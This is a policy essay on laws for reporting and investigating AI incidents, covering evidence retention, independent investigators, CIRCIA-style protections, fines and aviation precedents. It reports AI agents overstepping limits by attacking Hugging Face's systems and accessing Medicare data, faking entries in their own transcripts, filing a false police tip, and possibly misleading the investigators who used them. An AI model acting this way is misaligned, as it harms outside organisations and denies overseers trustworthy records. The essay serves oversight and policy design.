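Attribution leads investigators to the operator, but they also need the operator to have kept records. Sidhu and colleagues divide the necessary evidence into technical records, which show what the agent did and how its task or permissions changed, and organisational records, which show the safeguards the company had chosen, who approved the work and how staff could raise concerns. A transcript alone might show that an agent had internet access, but not whether anybody had decided to give it that access.

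Ordinary repairs can destroy evidence. OpenAI had a problem with agents on its systems in early July, and an outage on 4 July led to a security investigation. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the affected system, which erased the messages that agents had left on it. The company approved restarting its experiments on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Replacing the system was a reasonable security measure, but keeping a copy of the old one would have let investigators compare the earlier problem with the attack.

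GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. Storing the data should be affordable. Anthropic's largest search covered about 481 million transcripts. If they averaged 20 megabytes each, storing them all would cost about $200,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices of around two cents per gigabyte. Privacy is a stronger objection, because some transcripts contain customers' conversations. A law could limit the duty to tests, training and the developer's internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents happened and customers' data is less common.

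The records must also be kept where the agents can't tamper with them. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators found entries the agents had faked in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined, although all the fakes they found were small and obvious.

### Independent investigation

Those investigators were two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and let them speak to its staff. They thought this set an excellent precedent.

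The investigators' terms were still narrow. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. They also excluded whether training the agents to collaborate had contributed to their behaviour, which may be the question other developers most want answered. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the terms of the work. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it.

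The investigators also had far more material than they could read. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 146 working days to read at a minute each. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They admit they can't rule out that the model misled them.

METR now wants deeper investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Narrower initial inquiries could establish the basic facts more quickly.

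Cybersecurity has a precedent for outside investigation in the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021. Its members, government officials and private security specialists, reviewed major incidents and published their findings. Their 2024 report on Microsoft shows what an outside investigation can add. Hackers linked to China had read senior US officials' emails through Microsoft's service, and the State Department, a customer, noticed before Microsoft did. Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got in, and later told the board that it was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

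The board could not force companies to cooperate, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it reviewed. Its deputy chair was Heather Adkins, the Google executive who said in September 2026 that Gemini had "acted appropriately". The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. An investigator of AI incidents would be harder to abolish if Congress created it by statute, and it would need the power to demand records.

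GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants developers to draw up plans to fix what went wrong, and someone to check that they carry out those plans. EU rules don't require outside investigations or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons. Georgetown University's CSET has proposed a permanent independent agency to investigate incidents.

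Qualified, independent people would be hard to find. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, one of the authors listed by Ziosi and colleagues has joined Anthropic, another the state office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. An agency would need salaries competitive with the developers' and strict recusal rules.

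### The developers' objections

Developers have some reasonable objections. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that federal safety rules should concentrate on the highest-consequence risks. A full investigation of a false police tip would waste everyone's time, and investigators have little to spare. An agency could start with a short inquiry into the facts and go further only if an agent had reached an outside organisation or if only luck had prevented serious harm.

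Trade secrets are a harder problem, since the cause of an incident may lie in how the developer trained its model. OpenAI removed some such details from the METR and Redwood report to protect its intellectual property. Investigators need to see these details, but the public usually doesn't. The agency, not the developer, should decide what to leave out, after hearing the developer's case.

Developers can also rightly say that their own engineers understand the systems better than any outside investigator, and that answering questions takes them away from repairs, which matters most in the first days. US air accident investigations handle this by letting the manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts, while the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the manufacturer and the aviation regulator, writes the analysis and decides the probable cause.

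## Which legal protections would make developers report candidly?

A good report on an AI incident explains what failed, when the company noticed, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that these details could also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. Congress dealt with a milder version of this problem in CIRCIA by giving cyber incident reports legal protections.

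### What CIRCIA protects

The protections are set out in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*:

- Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not use information that they obtained solely from a report to CISA to regulate the company, which includes bringing an enforcement action. The bar does not apply if a regulator lets companies file with CISA to satisfy its own reporting rule.
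- Reports are exempt from public records requests under federal, state and local law.
- Reporting doesn't waive legal privilege. If a company's lawyers investigated the incident, it can share their findings with CISA and still keep them out of court.
- Nobody can use the report as evidence or obtain it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. The same applies to drafts and other records that the company created solely to prepare the report.
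- Nobody can sue a company for having submitted a report.

Companies that report voluntarily get the same protections.

The reasoning is that a victim should not be punished for asking for help. A hospital that contacts CISA during a ransomware attack wants assistance, and its report may help other hospitals avoid the same attack. If a regulator could use the report to fine the hospital for weak passwords, it would call its lawyers first and tell CISA as little as possible.

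The protections cover the report but not the incident itself. After a hospital reports an attack, patients can still sue it over leaked records and obtain its logs and emails, because those weren't created for the report. A regulator that hears about the attack from a patient can open a case. Regulators may also use what they learn from reports when they write new cybersecurity rules.

CIRCIA also gives companies a reason to report. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, CISA can ask it for information, and the law protects the answers. If the company ignores the request, CISA can issue a subpoena and pass what it obtains to regulators and prosecutors.

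### When the reporter caused the harm

The same wording in an AI law would protect a developer much more than it protects a hospital. It bars enforcement based on information that a government obtained "solely" through a report. A hospital's staff, patients and suppliers usually notice a serious attack, so a regulator often has another source. When an AI agent files false forms, the developer's report may be the only way anyone finds out, and the regulator could not use it for enforcement.

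People harmed by the agent would have a similar problem, because they could demand the developer's logs in a lawsuit only if they knew there was something to sue over. If an AI law also required removing the reporter's identity before a report is shared, as CIRCIA does, it would conceal the party responsible.

One CIRCIA provision would be harsher on an AI developer than on the victim of a cyberattack. It allows the government to use reports to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident. A hospital that reports an attack benefits from this because the criminal is somebody else, but a developer would have to consider whether investigators might look at its own staff. Prosecutors couldn't use the report as evidence, but they could follow the leads in it.

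A developer can probably use CIRCIA's protections already for some incidents. If its agent breaks into another company's systems, it can voluntarily report the break-in to CISA. But the protections apply only to reports to CISA, and the October practices also direct the details of control incidents to NIST and the National Security Agency. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to tell CISA everything and the other two agencies very little, even though those two are better placed to understand why the agent did it.

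In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their incidents, including their own mistakes, with no special legal protection. These accounts contradict the strong version of the main argument for protecting developers, which is that nobody will write a detailed account without protection, so regulators and victims lose nothing when the law shields it.

A weaker version of the argument is better supported. OpenAI's terms for the outside investigators excluded the question of whether its training had contributed to the agents' behaviour, and Google published nothing until a newspaper asked. The companies also wrote their accounts before any court had awarded damages for an incident of this kind, and the next account would probably be shorter after the first large award.

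### What the AI laws protect

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public records requests, but none of them limits how the state can use a report in an enforcement case.

Illinois separates reporting from enforcement the least. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to send its report to the state's emergency agency and to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the penalty. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, requires the office that receives reports to consider passing them to the attorney general. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows the state to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

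Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act. It also protects inspections, investigations and legal proceedings, so it is partly meant to help enforcement. It doesn't stop the AI Office, which receives the reports on general-purpose models, from using a report in a case against the company that sent it.

| | CIRCIA | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
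|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records laws | Exempt from public records law | Exempt, including after the office passes the report on | Exempt from public records law | Article 78 |
| Limit on use in enforcement | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Barred as evidence in court | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Treats a report as no admission of fault | Not expressly, but nobody can use it in court | No | No | No | No |

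An exemption from public records law stops a journalist from obtaining the report from the state, but it doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff from obtaining the company's copy in a lawsuit. None of the three state laws gives people harmed by a model a right to sue over a developer's failure to report, but all three leave other legal remedies in place, so those people could still sue for negligence.

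New York comes closest to a rule on fault. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a developer may still argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. This helps a company whose test supplier made the mistake, but it doesn't stop anyone from quoting the report. Two EU cyber laws, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, go further by providing that the mere act of notifying does not increase the notifier's liability. The AI Act's two reporting duties don't include this protection, though they easily could have.

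Too much confidentiality can also keep important information from other parts of government. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of what they learn from assessments of internal use, since those assessments may contain the information most relevant to national security. This criticism applies to California and Illinois, whose laws limit access to staff with a specific need to know and let the state share incident reports but not summaries of these assessments. New York's law lets its office send both to other government bodies.

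Keeping reports secret also requires securing them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain, including the agent's memory, tools and level of autonomy. The experts warned that reports could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A government office holding five developers' accounts of how their safeguards failed would be an attractive target. CIRCIA requires CISA to protect reports to a set federal standard. California and Illinois tell officials to guard internal-use summaries against unauthorised access but don't set a security standard for incident reports.

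### Fines and revenue

Legal protections matter more when the penalty for not reporting is small, and the state penalties are very small. Illinois and New York have the same maximum fines, and both states, like California, can fine only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Maximum penalty | Time a company with $20 billion a year takes to earn it |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation elsewhere) | 26 minutes |
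| $3 million (later violations in New York or Illinois) | 79 minutes |
| $600 million (EU, at 3% of turnover) | 11 days |

A company of that size that concealed ten incidents would face at most $10 million in penalties in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois.

Suppose a developer thinks a full report adds a 10% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $5 million. It also thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught if it says nothing. Its expected fine for silence in California would be $200,000. The maximum fine would have to exceed $25 million for the fine alone to make reporting cheaper. The EU's maximum is far above that, so the EU could rely on penalties where the states can't. Real companies also care about their reputation, and the damage from being caught would often exceed any fine.

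Still, even a very large fine mostly affects whether a company files a report, not what it writes. The three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. A company could comply in four sentences, and a fine won't make an engineer volunteer that she had doubts about the test setup a week earlier.

The small fines also limit what a state can offer in return for candid reports. A safe harbour that waived only California's penalty would be worth at most $1 million per violation. To change a developer's behaviour, it would have to cover something the developer fears more, such as a federal investigation or a lawsuit. Protection against lawsuits also costs injured outsiders the most.

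*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes an incentive alongside liability safe harbours. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A deposit of $100 million returned over five years would put $20 million a year at stake, more than most state fines. It would be hard to persuade companies to join voluntarily on those terms, but a law could require the deposit.

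### Four designs for one incident

Suppose an AI law had covered the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reported it on 21 July 2026, the day it told the public. Suppose also that Hugging Face wants OpenAI to pay for investigating and repairing its systems, and that California's attorney general, who did announce an investigation, wants to know whether OpenAI was careless. The table shows how four kinds of protection would affect them.

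| Design | What OpenAI would gain | What the attorney general could do | What Hugging Face could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nobody could fine or sue it over the attack | Nothing | Nothing, so it would bear its own costs |
| Bar on using the report | Nobody could quote the report against it | Investigate, using OpenAI's logs and emails | Sue, using the same records |
| Conditional safe harbour | No government penalty if it met the conditions | Check the conditions and seek a penalty if OpenAI had broken one | Sue, using the report as well |
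| Separate learning reports | Its detailed account would never reach an enforcer | Investigate, using a short factual notice and OpenAI's records | Sue, using the notice and the records |

Full immunity would produce the frankest reports, since OpenAI's lawyers would have little reason to remove anything. But Hugging Face, which did nothing wrong, would bear the losses from OpenAI's mistake. Immunity would also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents, because a developer that spent nothing on securing its tests would owe no more than one that spent millions.

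A bar on using the report is essentially CIRCIA's design. It works reasonably well for Hugging Face, which already knows about the attack and can ask a court for OpenAI's transcripts. Its weakness is that it protects only records created solely for the report. OpenAI's engineers would have analysed the cause of the attack anyway, to prevent a repeat, so a plaintiff could obtain their analysis. OpenAI could have lawyers direct the investigation to make it privileged, but then fewer engineers would see the results.

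A safe harbour could require the developer to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred, preserve the evidence, notify everyone affected and cooperate with investigators. OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July, so it would have met the deadline. It is less clear that it would have met the evidence condition, because on 6 July, five days before the attack began, it replaced a system and erased the messages its agents had left there. OpenAI would have complied if the duty to preserve evidence started with the reported incident, but it might have lost its protection for a sensible repair if the duty also covered earlier signs of trouble.

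The law would therefore need a fixed retention period that applies before anyone suspects an incident. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems may be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the logs may be gone before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. Anthropic's July search missed its January break-in, which the company found only later. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have had no evidence left to find.

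A safe harbour with strict conditions also gives a company no reason to report once it has broken one of them. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare access 29 days after finding it. Under a 72-hour condition, it would have lost all protection on the fourth day. Protection should therefore shrink with delay. For example, a company that reported within 72 hours might avoid the whole penalty, and one that reported within 30 days might avoid half.

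Under the last design, the developer sends a short notice with the basic facts to the regulator and a detailed account to a body with no power to punish anyone. The US aviation regulator uses a similar arrangement for the best-known voluntary scheme, which is run by NASA because NASA doesn't regulate pilots. Wei and Heim treat whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulator as one of the main differences between reporting systems.

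OpenAI could have discussed in its detailed account whether training its agents to collaborate had contributed to the attack, since no enforcer would have read it. NASA protects pilots partly by removing their names from reports, but there are so few AI developers that readers could often guess which company had written an account. The separation between the learning body and enforcers would therefore have to be set in law, with penalties for officials who broke it. The public might also be angry to learn that one part of the government had known about a company's recklessness while another was investigating it. The learning body should at least be able to pass on any sign of a continuing danger.

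The last two designs work well together. A developer that gave prompt notice and preserved its records would earn relief from penalties, and its engineers could explain the causes in an account that nobody could use against the company. Hugging Face would keep its right to sue and its access to the transcripts. A plaintiff would lose only the engineers' explanation, which they might not have given without the protection.

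GovAI recommends piloting safe harbour arrangements to encourage candid, early reporting. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection developers need. They would need a guarantee that reports filed during the pilot would stay protected after it ended, because their lawyers would not approve candid reports without one.

Independent investigators could test whether legal protection makes reports more candid by getting full access to a few incidents and comparing their findings with what the company reported. This would be a better test than counting reports before and after the protection takes effect, which would show little with so few companies. If protected reports left out as much as the accounts that companies published in 2026, the protection would not be worth granting.

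### What aviation shows

EU Regulation 376/2014 shows that a law can require people to report without punishing those who do. Pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report, within 72 hours, events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority.

In return, governments must not bring proceedings over unintended breaches of the law that they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame or liability, and employers may not penalise staff for what they report. The protection does not apply if the person acted wilfully, or if they both seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility.

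A 2001 Danish law protected air traffic controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

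The example carries over only partly to AI, because the EU aviation regulation mainly protects individuals, while airlines remain subject to inspections and can lose their licences. The closest equivalent for AI would protect an engineer who left internet access on during a test, but would do much less for the company. That would still be useful, because employees often see a problem first. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some employees who report their employer's dangers or violations, but it doesn't protect an engineer who reports her own mistake.

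An aviation incident can have many witnesses, including two pilots, a controller and sometimes passengers, and several of them have a duty to report it. If one keeps quiet, another may still report the incident, which makes it safer to protect information that came only from a report.

The Montreal Convention, which governs most international flights, also requires airlines to compensate injured passengers up to a set limit even if the airline did nothing wrong. Because passengers don't have to prove fault to receive this money, they lose relatively little when safety reports are shielded. An AI law could likewise make developers pay outsiders' direct costs, such as Hugging Face's repairs, whenever an agent caused them without being instructed to. Hugging Face would then need OpenAI's report much less to recover those costs, and OpenAI's engineers would have less to fear from writing it.

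The exception for serious disregard of an obvious risk would be useful too, but what counts as obvious would change quickly. For example, a company might reasonably have failed to check in January 2026 whether a supplier's hacking test could reach the internet, but not after four developers had trouble with the same supplier.

### Notices and warnings outside the shield

None of the three state laws requires a developer to notify the people or organisations its model harmed. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they require disclosure to an appropriate authority, which might not pass it on. A protected report to a regulator should never replace notice to those affected.

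The notice to affected parties should contain the facts they need to protect themselves: what the agent did and when, which systems or records it reached, what it left behind, and whom to call. Philadelphia's police needed to know that the murder tip was false and when it had arrived. The explanation of why the model invented the tip could stay in the protected account, because the police didn't need it.

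Recipients should be free to use the notice in court. Otherwise, a developer could deprive its victim of the evidence needed to sue by sending the notice. Companies might respond by sending vague notices, which is a good reason for the law to list the facts a notice must include. The law could also provide that sending a notice is not an admission of fault. That would hurt recipients little, since they would still have the facts.

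Governments also have to be able to warn the public. Article 78 of the EU AI Act preserves the authorities' power to issue warnings despite its confidentiality rules, and an American law should do the same. The states' annual summaries must be anonymised and come far too late to serve as warnings. The first are due in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

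A warning has to name the model if users are expected to stop using it or restrict what it can do, but it doesn't have to reveal how the developer trained the model or who its customers are. The agency could give the developer a day to object to the wording, but the developer should not be able to block the warning.
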